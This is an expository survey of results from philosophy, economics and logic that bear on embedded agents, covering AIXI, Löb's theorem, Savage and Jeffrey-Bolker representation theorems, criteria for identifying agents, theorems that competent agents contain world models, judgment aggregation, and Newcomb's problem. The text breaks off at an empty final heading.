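# Results from philosophy, economics and logic that bear on embedded agents

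## What is an embedded agent, and which textbook assumptions does it break?

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. Every person, robot and running computer program is one. Textbook theories of rational choice mostly describe a dualistic agent instead, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out this contrast and lists the problems it raises. Philosophers, economists and logicians had already met many of these problems, usually while studying other subjects, such as games, rational belief or the foundations of arithmetic.

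### The dualistic agent

Demski and Garrabrant picture the dualistic agent as Alexei, a very clever video game player. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game amounts to a function from button presses to pixels. If he knows the function, he can in principle choose easily by computing the score $f(a)$ of every available action $a$ and taking the action with the highest score, written $\arg\max_a f(a)$.

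If Alexei does not know which game is running, he needs credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and a rule for revising them. Bayes' law is the standard rule. On seeing evidence $e$, the agent changes its credence in a hypothesis $h$ to

$$P(h\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

Suppose an agent starts with credence 1/2 that a coin is fair and 1/2 that it has two heads. Three heads in a row have probability 1/8 if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads, so after seeing them the agent's credence that the coin is fair drops to 1/9.

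To act on its credences, the agent maximises expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A common defence of this rule is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. The theorem concerns an agent that can rank any two lotteries over outcomes, without cycles in its ranking. The ranking must not flip abruptly when probabilities shift slightly, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must leave their order unchanged. An agent that meets these conditions ranks lotteries exactly as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Levine also notes that exact updating, and exact maximisation over all possible futures, would take unlimited computing power.

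The computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined these parts in AIXI, the model dualistic agent. At step $k$ it picks

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. A program is included if it would output the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when given the actions $a$. Its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so shorter programs get more weight. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment may send back, and the maxima pick the best action at each step up to the horizon $m$.

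AIXI considers only environments that are programs, but no program can compute AIXI's own choices. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, just as nothing in a video game can reach through the screen and alter the player.

### Four differences

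Emmy, the embedded counterpart of Alexei, lives inside the game. Demski and Garrabrant list four differences between the two and warn that these overlap heavily.

Emmy has no screen or controller separating her from the world. Her choice is a fact about the world, and other parts of the world may depend on the same computation that produces it, for example a second robot running her program. This breaks the assumption that outcomes are a function of the action, with everything else held fixed. When Emmy considers a different choice, it is unclear whether she should imagine the second robot choosing differently too. Conditional probability doesn't help if she is already certain that she will not take action $A$, because then $P(A)=0$ and the probability of any outcome $B$ given $A$ is $0/0$, which is undefined. Agents that reason by proof can even take a $5 bill when a $10 bill is on offer.

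Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an exact model of it, which would have to include a full-size model of herself along with everything else. She therefore cannot count on realizability, the assumption that her prior gives some weight to the true environment, which game theorists call a grain of truth. Suppose the earlier coin lands heads 60% of the time. The first tail refutes the two-headed hypothesis, and from then on the agent is wrongly certain that the coin is fair. Bayesian learning still gives her one guarantee. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened, her total score never falls more than $-\log P(h)$ below that of any hypothesis $h$, however long she goes on. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this guarantee covers only her predictions. Her credences may oscillate forever, and her estimates of averages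 or hidden causes may be badly wrong.

Emmy is also too small to be logically omniscient. A textbook Bayesian is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes. Emmy might know the laws of physics and the exact starting state of her universe without having worked out what follows from them.

Unlike Alexei, Emmy can reason about herself and change herself, either by rewriting her program or by building a successor. This breaks the textbook assumption that the agent stays the same while it learns. A Bayesian learner begins with all its hypotheses and only shifts weight among them. The usual argument for updating this way is that any other method lets the agent's actions on Monday conflict with its actions on Tuesday. An agent too small for full Bayesian updating loses that protection and needs some other reason to trust what it will become. If it accepts only proofs as reasons, a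 theorem of logic discussed below is an obstacle to that trust.

Finally, Emmy is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible, and the theories that describe him assume one agent with one set of goals. Emmy might set one part of herself to making money for some larger purpose, and that part might then pursue money at the expense of that purpose. Because she is built from ordinary parts, her world can also contain other agents as complex as she is. AIXI has no hypothesis for a world that contains a second AIXI, because it considers only computable hypotheses and AIXI is uncomputable.

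Researchers often treat the question of how badly AIXI would do if simply embedded as more settled than it is. Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, a variant that treats its actions and percepts as one sequence with one source. They considered a very simple environment that returns each action bit as the percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the percepts it receives shrinks to zero, although a person would see the pattern at once. Those sequences are uncomputable and picked by an adversary, so joint AIXI might never produce one through its own choices. Wyeth and Hutter also found that if they rescale its probabilities to add up to one, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

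### Mutual prediction and fixed points

An embedded agent's beliefs can change the thing they are about. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders read the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Let $g(p)$ be the probability that the builders turn left after reading a forecast that they will turn left with probability $p$. The forecast is accurate exactly when $g(p)=p$, which makes $p$ a fixed point of $g$. If the builders turn left whenever $p$ is below 1/2 and right otherwise, $g$ has no fixed point, so every forecast is wrong. If $g$ is continuous, it must have a fixed point, because $g(p)-p$ cannot be negative at $p=0$ or positive at $p=1$, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range. For example, if the builders turn left with probability $1-p$, a forecast of 1/2 is accurate.

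Game theory relies on the same device. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, no definite pair of moves is an equilibrium, because the loser, or either player in a tie, would do better with a different move. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, every move does equally well on average, so neither has a reason to change. Demski and Garrabrant object that the equilibrium assumes the players have correct beliefs about each other without explaining how they could have learned them. It also gives agents a special status within the world, which is close to dualism again.

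### Löb's theorem

Self-reference takes a sharper form when an agent reasons by proof. A proof system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements mechanically. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, which lets arithmetic express the sentence "some number codes a proof of $P$". Logicians abbreviate this sentence as $\Box P$. It is a sentence in the system's own language, whereas "the system proves $P$" is a claim about the system made from outside it.

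The formula $\Box P \to P$ means "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved what is now called Löb's theorem, that **if a proof system proves $\Box P \to P$, it already proves $P$.** A trustworthy system therefore cannot prove $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$, though one would expect it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had asked three years earlier, whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. It is, because the system proves $\Box P \to P$ when $P$ is such a sentence.

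In the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the proof with a paradox. Let $S$ be the sentence "if $S$ is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that $S$ is true. Then what $S$ states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if $S$ is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is what $S$ states. So $S$ is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

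Arithmetic cannot express "is true" for its own sentences, which blocks the paradox. But it can express "is provable", and replacing "true" with "provable" makes the argument sound. The proof needs three facts about the system. If the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. It proves that if $A \to B$ and $A$ are both provable, so is $B$. And it proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$ for every $A$. Now suppose that the system proves $\Box P \to P$, and let $S$ be a sentence that it proves equivalent to $\Box S \to P$.

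1. The system can reason as follows. If $S$ has a proof, then so does $\Box S \to P$, and so does $\Box S$; together these give a proof of $P$. Hence $\Box S \to \Box P$.
2. Adding the assumption $\Box P \to P$ gives $\Box S \to P$.
3. That is equivalent to $S$, so the system has proved $S$, and it can therefore prove $\Box S$.
4. From $\Box S$ and $\Box S \to P$ it derives $P$.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which $P$ is a contradiction, $\bot$. The sentence $\Box\bot \to \bot$ is equivalent to "no contradiction is provable", which expresses the system's consistency. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this sentence also proves $\bot$, so a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains machine-checked proofs of both theorems.

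A system's proof of its own consistency would be worth little anyway, as Schwarz notes, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. More seriously, a system that cannot prove its own consistency cannot prove the consistency of a stronger system either. Patrick LaVictoire explained in MIRI's *New report* (2015) that the theorem is relevant to AI because it illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

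### How an outside result can carry over

Some theorems apply directly to an embedded agent because it meets their assumptions. Löb's theorem, for example, requires a proof system strong enough for arithmetic but assumes nothing about the boundary between the agent and the world. The theorem ignores limits on proof length, but in 2019 Andrew Critch published a bounded version for programs that must stop searching at some point. Critch assumed that the system can check a proof with an internal proof whose length grows only in proportion to the original's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a proved polynomial bound and shows that the bound is enough.

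An impossibility result can be useful even where no positive theorem survives, because designers can learn from it what to stop attempting. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that no sufficiently rich, consistent system with mechanically checkable axioms can prove or disprove every statement. Demski and Garrabrant conclude from it that no computable assignment of credences can agree with all the consequences of such a system, so a designer must give up either computability or full consistency. Impossibility results also depend on assumptions. For example, Löb's theorem constrains an agent that accepts its successor only on the basis of a proof, but does not directly constrain one that relies on credences.

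Other outside work supplies a test case or a distinction rather than a theorem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box with money or leaves it empty, depending on its forecast of what you will choose. Philosophers have used the problem since 1969 to separate theories of rational choice that agree in nearly all other cases. The set-up is realistic for a program that others can copy and run in advance. In a blog post, Schwarz distinguishes the best act for someone already in a given situation from the best decision rule for an engineer to build into an agent. The two can differ, and many disputes about prediction depend on which one a writer has in mind.

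### Two literatures

That post, Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, came out of a failed attempt to bring the two literatures together. It gives the substance of his referee report on a paper submitted by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The paper was on functional decision theory, which tells an agent to ask what would happen if its decision procedure gave one output or another. Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through an earlier round. He thought its point was significant but found the writing unclear, the arguments weak and the relation to existing work poorly explained. He argued that in places the theory read like a version of causal decision theory, which philosophers had long had, combined with unusual claims about what "would" happen.

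Publication habits widened the gap. On the reading list on the web page for MIRI's *Embedded Agency*, all six items under decision theory are preprints, technical reports or posts. The whole list includes only one journal article, on disappointment after decisions in management. The paper cites more work, including by philosophers on Newcomb's problem and economists on learning in games. The forum post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* reports that many people in the online rationality community took functional decision theory very seriously, that academic decision theorists did not, and that the two sides had hardly discussed it in public.

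In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a forum dialogue from November 2023, mattmacdermott asked whether the subject should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another participant, complained that young researchers were wasting their talent on rediscovering known results. One proposal was to send junior alignment researchers to work with senior academics in other fields, who may not know that their expertise applies. A commenter on the dialogue argued that the field's ties to AI alignment are historical and motivational, and that its technical subject is the nature of agents. If that is right, the older disciplines have long been working on part of the same subject.

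Some work has crossed between fields. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), published in a leading philosophy journal, defended functional decision theory with new counterexamples to its rivals. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, started from Demski and Garrabrant's contrast and designed learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. To work out how such agents behave together, they adapted one equilibrium concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn and another from the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who had studied how players of a repeated game learn to predict one another.

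## What makes part of the world a single agent with beliefs and goals?

Whoever writes down a model of a dualistic agent specifies its beliefs and goals by supplying a prior and a utility function. A robot in the world is a collection of parts that obey physics, with no labels marking its beliefs or goals. Anyone who calls it an agent needs grounds for deciding which parts of the world belong to it, what it believes and what it wants. The best-developed formal approach starts from its preferences.

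### Savage: acts as functions

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a representation theorem, which means it derives a numerical description of an agent from preferences that meet certain axioms. It takes probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from preferences as well.

Savage described a decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. States are ways the world might be whatever the agent does, and an act is a function from states to outcomes. Comparing bets reveals credences: an agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry must think rain likelier. Finer comparisons turn this ordering into numbers, and bets at those odds then measure how much the agent values each outcome. The main axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that states in which two acts have the same outcome make no difference to which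 act the agent prefers. Under this and several other axioms, Savage proved that there is exactly one probability $P$, and a utility function $u$ unique apart from its zero and unit, such that the agent weakly prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s)).$$

The proof requires preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. Three states and four outcomes give 64 acts, and many acts could not exist. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although no coin toss can determine the weather.

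The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that Savage's framework is wrong for an agent inside the world, because such an agent should be able to rank every proposition it can entertain, including ones about itself, and should not have to rank things it considers impossible. The agent's own act is not an event in Savage's framework, so it has no probability. Elliott's *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* argues that agents can have credences about acts they are still considering, and that this undermines philosophical arguments built on Savage's theorem. The requirement to rank impossible acts is easier to relax. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu recovered essentially Savage's result while assuming only two acts that each have a single outcome,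 whatever the state.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: acts as events

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division between acts, states and outcomes. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), preferences, credences and utilities all apply to propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go swimming". An act is the proposition that the agent performs it, an event in the same world as everything else. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then

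$$U(A \text{ or } B)=\frac{P(A)\,U(A)+P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Suppose an agent assigns credence 0.2 and utility 10 to swimming without getting cramp, and credence 0.05 and utility −20 to swimming and getting cramp. The utility of swimming is then $(2-1)/0.25=4$. The agent never has to imagine a world with different causal laws, because it only combines propositions with "or" and keeps the credences it already has.

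In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, Bolker (1967) set out a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. One of its axioms, averaging, places "$A$ or $B$" between $A$ and $B$ in the ranking. In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explains that averaging alone is too weak, because it allows rankings that no probability and utility could generate. A further axiom, impartiality, excludes them. Take two incompatible propositions $A$ and $B$ that the agent likes equally, and a worse one, $C$. Adding $C$ as an alternative lowers the value of both, and lowers the less probable one more. So the agent is indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$" exactly when it thinks $A$ and $B$ are equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to have the same result whichever $C$ is chosen.

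The theorem still requires more than an embedded agent has. It assumes a complete ranking of infinitely many propositions, each of which can be divided into more specific ones. It also treats logically equivalent propositions as identical, which amounts to assuming logical omniscience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could complete its ranking without violating the other axioms. A finite agent might meet this weaker completeness requirement.

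The price of Jeffrey's framework is uniqueness. Choose the utility scale so that a proposition certain to be true has utility 0, and let

$$P'(A)=P(A)\,(1+c\,U(A)),\qquad U'(A)=\frac{U(A)}{1+c\,U(A)},$$

with $c$ small enough to keep $1+c\,U(A)$ positive. The new pair ranks every proposition exactly as the old pair did. Suppose heads and tails each have credence 1/2, heads is worth 1 and tails is worth −1. With $c=1/2$, heads has credence 3/4 and utility 2/3, while tails has credence 1/4 and utility −2. Someone who knew all of the agent's preferences still could not tell whether it thought heads likelier than tails. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that this always happens: two different probability functions on such a domain must order some propositions differently. Uniqueness returns if utility has no upper or lower bound, or if the agent also reports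 which propositions it finds likelier.

Jeffrey paired the framework with evidential decision theory, but an agent can use one without the other. Joyce (1999) proved a theorem in Bolker's style that also applies to causal decision theory.

### When is the description earned?

If "agent" means only something whose behaviour would be optimal given some goal and beliefs, almost everything is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic pattern of behaviour is the only optimal response to some combination of goal and environment. The proof is simple because the environment can be chosen so that any departure from the pattern makes success permanently impossible. Checking only whether a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal and environment therefore can't distinguish agents from other systems.

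The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a stricter condition. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if an observer can predict it reliably and well by assuming that it will do what is rational given the beliefs and desires attributed to it. He called this the intentional stance, and distinguished it from predicting a system from its physics (the physical stance) or from what its designer built it to do (the design stance). Saying that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from its weight. But an opponent can predict a chess program's moves without reading its code by assuming that it wants to win. The trivial goals in McGregor and colleagues' theorem fail Dennett's condition in the same way as the lectern's, and McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet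 determine which attributions are useful.

Dennett's condition leaves it unclear whose predictions should count, since an observer with unlimited computing power could predict the chess program from physics and would gain nothing from the intentional stance. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked instead how all the physical facts about a person, Karl, determine what he believes, wants and means by his words. Lewis answered with constraints on the whole interpretation. Karl's beliefs should be reasonable given his evidence, his desires should be intelligible, and together they should make his actions rational. Lewis later stressed that fitting the behaviour is not enough, because perverse beliefs can always compensate for perverse desires. For people, the missing constraint comes from assuming that Karl resembles his interpreters. That assumption gives weaker support when the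 system is a machine with an unfamiliar history, because nobody knows in advance which desires to count as intelligible.

### Finding agents in physical systems

Both philosophers begin with a system that somebody has already picked out. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and colleagues looked for the boundary itself. They define an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. Let $S_t$ be the state of a candidate system and $E_t$ the state of everything else, and let $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, measure how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Then

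$$I(S_t,E_t;S_{t+1})=I(S_t;S_{t+1})+I(E_t;S_{t+1}\mid S_t).$$

The term $I(S_t;S_{t+1})$ measures how well the system's present predicts its future, and a high value marks an organism-like individual. The remaining term measures what the environment adds to the prediction, and is high when outside events drive the system. A related quantity, $I(S_t;S_{t+1}\mid E_t)$, identifies colony-like individuals, whose present still helps predict their future once the environment is known. These definitions don't require a wall or membrane, so a program that runs across several servers could count as one individual. But a disk full of data also preserves information very well, and we wouldn't say it has goals.

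Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, take the boundary between system and environment as given and define when the system can be interpreted as having beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of its environment.) Their system is a machine with an internal state, inputs that change the state, and an output that depends on it. An interpretation specifies a goal and assigns each internal state a set of credences about some hidden state of affairs. They accept an interpretation if it meets two conditions. Whenever an input changes the internal state, the new credences must follow from the old ones and the input by Bayes' law. Every output must also be the best action for achieving the goal, given the current credences.

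One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as its credence that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Start it at 0, so that it is certain the hidden state is 2. According to the interpretation, its next action changes the hidden state to 1 with probability 1/2, after which input 1 has probability 1/5 if the hidden state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. On receiving input 1, a Bayesian would move to credence

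$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35}=\tfrac14,$$

and the machine's internal state does move to 0.25. The machine also changes its output at 0.1188, which is where the best action changes.

This condition is stricter than matching behaviour, because it constrains what happens inside the machine. It still doesn't require the hidden state to exist, because Biehl and Virgo test whether the machine's beliefs are consistent, and the same machine can pass in a world nothing like the one in the interpretation. They also require exact Bayesian updating, which an embedded agent rarely has the resources for. McGregor and colleagues found a related difficulty with limited memory. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver who cannot remember earlier junctions does best by choosing at random, and no beliefs we could attribute to that driver update in the way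 their theory requires.

### What competent agents must know

An agent's success can show that its beliefs match the real world. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps choosing well when the workings of its environment change must have learned a causal model of that environment, meaning a model of what affects what.

A simple example shows how behaviour can reveal such a model. Suppose that taking an umbrella is the better choice exactly when the chance of rain exceeds 1/2. An experimenter forces rain with probability $\alpha$, leaves the weather alone otherwise, and tells the agent $\alpha$. If the natural chance of rain is $p$, the total chance is $\alpha+(1-\alpha)p$. An optimal agent that starts taking the umbrella at $\alpha=3/8$ reveals that $p=1/5$, because $3/8+5/8\cdot1/5=1/2$. The experimenter can then push a barometer's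 needle to "storm", tell the agent, and repeat the test. If the agent still switches at 3/8, it is treating the barometer as a sign of rain, not a cause.

Richens and Everitt did this in general, using mixtures of interventions, each of which replaces a variable's value with a function of that value. For almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, an agent's optimal responses determine every causal link and every probability among the variables that affect its utility. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most a small amount $\delta$, the errors grow in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may go undetected. Levine contrasts such an agent with a thermostat. If someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools a room that is already too cold.

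The theorem relies on strong assumptions, including that the experimenter knows the agent's utility function, that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, and that its decision doesn't affect that environment. An embedded agent violates the last condition. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment. But the original theorem doesn't cover interventions on the agent's own decision, which matter when someone can rewrite the agent.

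Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, varied the goals instead of the environment. Their agent sees the full state of a finite environment with fixed laws, in which every state is reachable from every other. It receives goals made of up to $n$ steps, and succeeds at each with at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable probability. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query the agent's choices can compute an estimate $\hat P$ with

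$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to give the agent either-or goals, such as making the transition happen either at most $k$ times in a series of attempts or more than $k$ times. A competent agent pursues whichever is likelier, so the value of $k$ at which it switches reveals $P$. For $P=1/2$, if an agent is only half as successful as possible on goals of 101 steps, its choices still determine $P$ to within 0.1. With goals of 10,001 steps, they determine it to within 0.01.

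Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random.

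These theorems improve on an old claim from cybernetics, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Under the 1970 theorem behind that claim, a regulator that does the same thing in every state would count as a model. The new results establish that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent represents the model anywhere or plans with it. Perhaps their most useful implication for embedded agents is that an agent too small to hold an accurate model of its environment cannot succeed at every long goal there, however its designers train it.

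### Agents made of parts

The parts of an embedded agent may disagree. Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem in groups of people, starting from a puzzle in legal theory. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable exactly when there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
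|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but majority voting leads the court to accept both conditions for liability and reject liability. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent verdicts on every question if it accepts any consistent opinions from the judges, treats the judges equally, and applies the same rule to every proposition. Under such a procedure, the verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Here "valid", "broken" and "not liable" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Accepting none is also inconsistent if the court must decide every question, because it would then hold that there was no valid contract, that nobody broke it, and that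 the defendant is liable.

A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and deducing the verdict, but it then finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. It can also vote on liability alone and give no collective reasons. A designer whose agent pools the opinions of several modules faces the same choice. To be consistent, the agent will have to hold some beliefs that differ from the majority opinion of its modules.

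Goals combine more smoothly if the whole respects unanimity among its parts. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered individuals and a society whose preferences all fit expected utility theory. He assumed that society is indifferent between two options when everyone is, and prefers $A$ to $B$ when someone does and nobody prefers $B$. He proved that society's utility is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights that the theorem doesn't supply. If the individuals are parts of one agent, the whole agent must maximise a weighted sum of its parts' utilities.

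Broome shows that parts can form a single agent only if they agree on the probability of every event, assuming that the preferences of the parts and the whole fit expected utility theory and that the whole respects unanimity. Suppose two modules of a robot compete for a battery charge, and one gives rain credence 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Both would rather bet on the weather, with the first getting the whole charge if it rains and the second getting it otherwise, than split the charge, since each expects to win 0.9 of it instead of half. A robot with a single credence that weights the modules equally sees no advantage in the bet, because one full charge gets used either way, so it ignores their unanimous preference. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that an agent serving two parties with different beliefs must give more weight over time to whichever party predicts better, or it will leave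 both worse off than necessary.

One way out is to respect unanimity only about final outcomes and ignore the parts' preferences over gambles, which reflect their beliefs. Broome doubts that final outcomes exist. How good a swim is depends on the chance of cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, every proposition divides further in this way, so this solution is unavailable in the framework that best suits an embedded agent. Broome does allow that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes.

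Sometimes the parts never settle on weights, and the agent is left with incomplete preferences. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if such preferences satisfy the other von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, with continuity in a suitable form, they can be represented by a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected value as the second. The agent therefore behaves like a committee in which any member can veto a preference for one lottery over another.

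Suppose one member values option $x$ at 5 and option $y$ at 1, while another values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 5. The agent has no preference between them. If $x$ is improved slightly, so that the members value it at 6 and 1, the agent prefers the improved option to the original $x$ but still has no preference between the improved option and $y$. An agent that was indifferent between $x$ and $y$ would prefer the improved option to $y$, so lacking a preference is different from being indifferent.

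The members of such a committee have a reason to merge. Suppose the committee will receive one of two offers, each with probability 1/2. One offer gives the first member 3 and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If each member vetoes whatever hurts it, both end with 0. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain 1. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that such bargains push an agent with incomplete preferences towards complete ones. But once an offer arrives, the member who loses by it wants to veto it, so the merger lasts only if the agent can hold its parts to the bargain.

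## How should an agent choose when others have predicted its choice?

An embedded agent chooses through a physical process, which other people can learn about before it finishes. They might have watched the agent in similar situations, read its code or run a copy of it. If they act on their prediction before the agent chooses, its choice is evidence about what they did. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether the agent should take that evidence into account.

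### Newcomb's problem

The dispute began with Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), which presents a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take just that box.

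| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. But nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, the agent weights each outcome by the probability of the state $s$ given that it performs the act $a$:

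$$U_{\text{evidential}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(a,s).$$

The states here are the two possible forecasts. If we treat dollars as utility and the predictor is right with probability $p$ whatever the agent does, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000\,p+1{,}001{,}000\,(1-p)$. At $p=0.99$ these are 990,000 and 11,000. One box is better whenever $p$ exceeds 0.5005. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) points out that high enough stakes can create such a problem even when the predictor is barely better than chance. Someone who has tested an earlier version of a program could easily predict its choice that well.

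Causal decision theory replaces $P(s\mid a)$ with the probability that $s$ would hold if the agent did $a$, written $P(a>s)$:

$$U_{\text{causal}}(a)=\sum_s P(a>s)\,u(a,s).$$

The forecast is in the past, so the agent's choice cannot affect it, and $P(a>s)=P(s)$. If the agent's credence that the million is there is $q$, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000$, so the agent should take both whatever $q$ is.

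### The case for causal decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this formula to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in print six years later. They distinguished how welcome the news of an act would be from how well the act would serve the agent's goals. The two usually go together, but they differ when an act is a sign of something good that it doesn't cause. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent should care about what its act would achieve.

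Lewis reached the same verdict without relying on conditionals such as "if I tossed the coin, it would land heads", which may have no definite truth value. His agent considers hypotheses about how everything it cares about depends causally on its acts, and averages the value of each act over them using its present credences. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the million is there whatever the agent does, and the other is that it is missing whatever the agent does. Taking both boxes is better under each. Lewis accused evidential decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news".

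The obvious objection to causal decision theory is that people who take one box get rich. James Joyce, a leading defender of the theory, answers that the predictor gave the two kinds of people different options. Those who take both boxes usually find the opaque box empty but get the $1,000 that was available, while those who take one box give up $1,000 they could have had. Causal decision theorists can also agree that you gain by becoming a one-boxer before the predictor examines you, because your disposition then helps cause the million to be there. They deny only that taking one box is rational once the contents of the boxes are fixed. This concession matters to engineers, who usually write an agent's code before any predictor reads it.

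### Signs and causes

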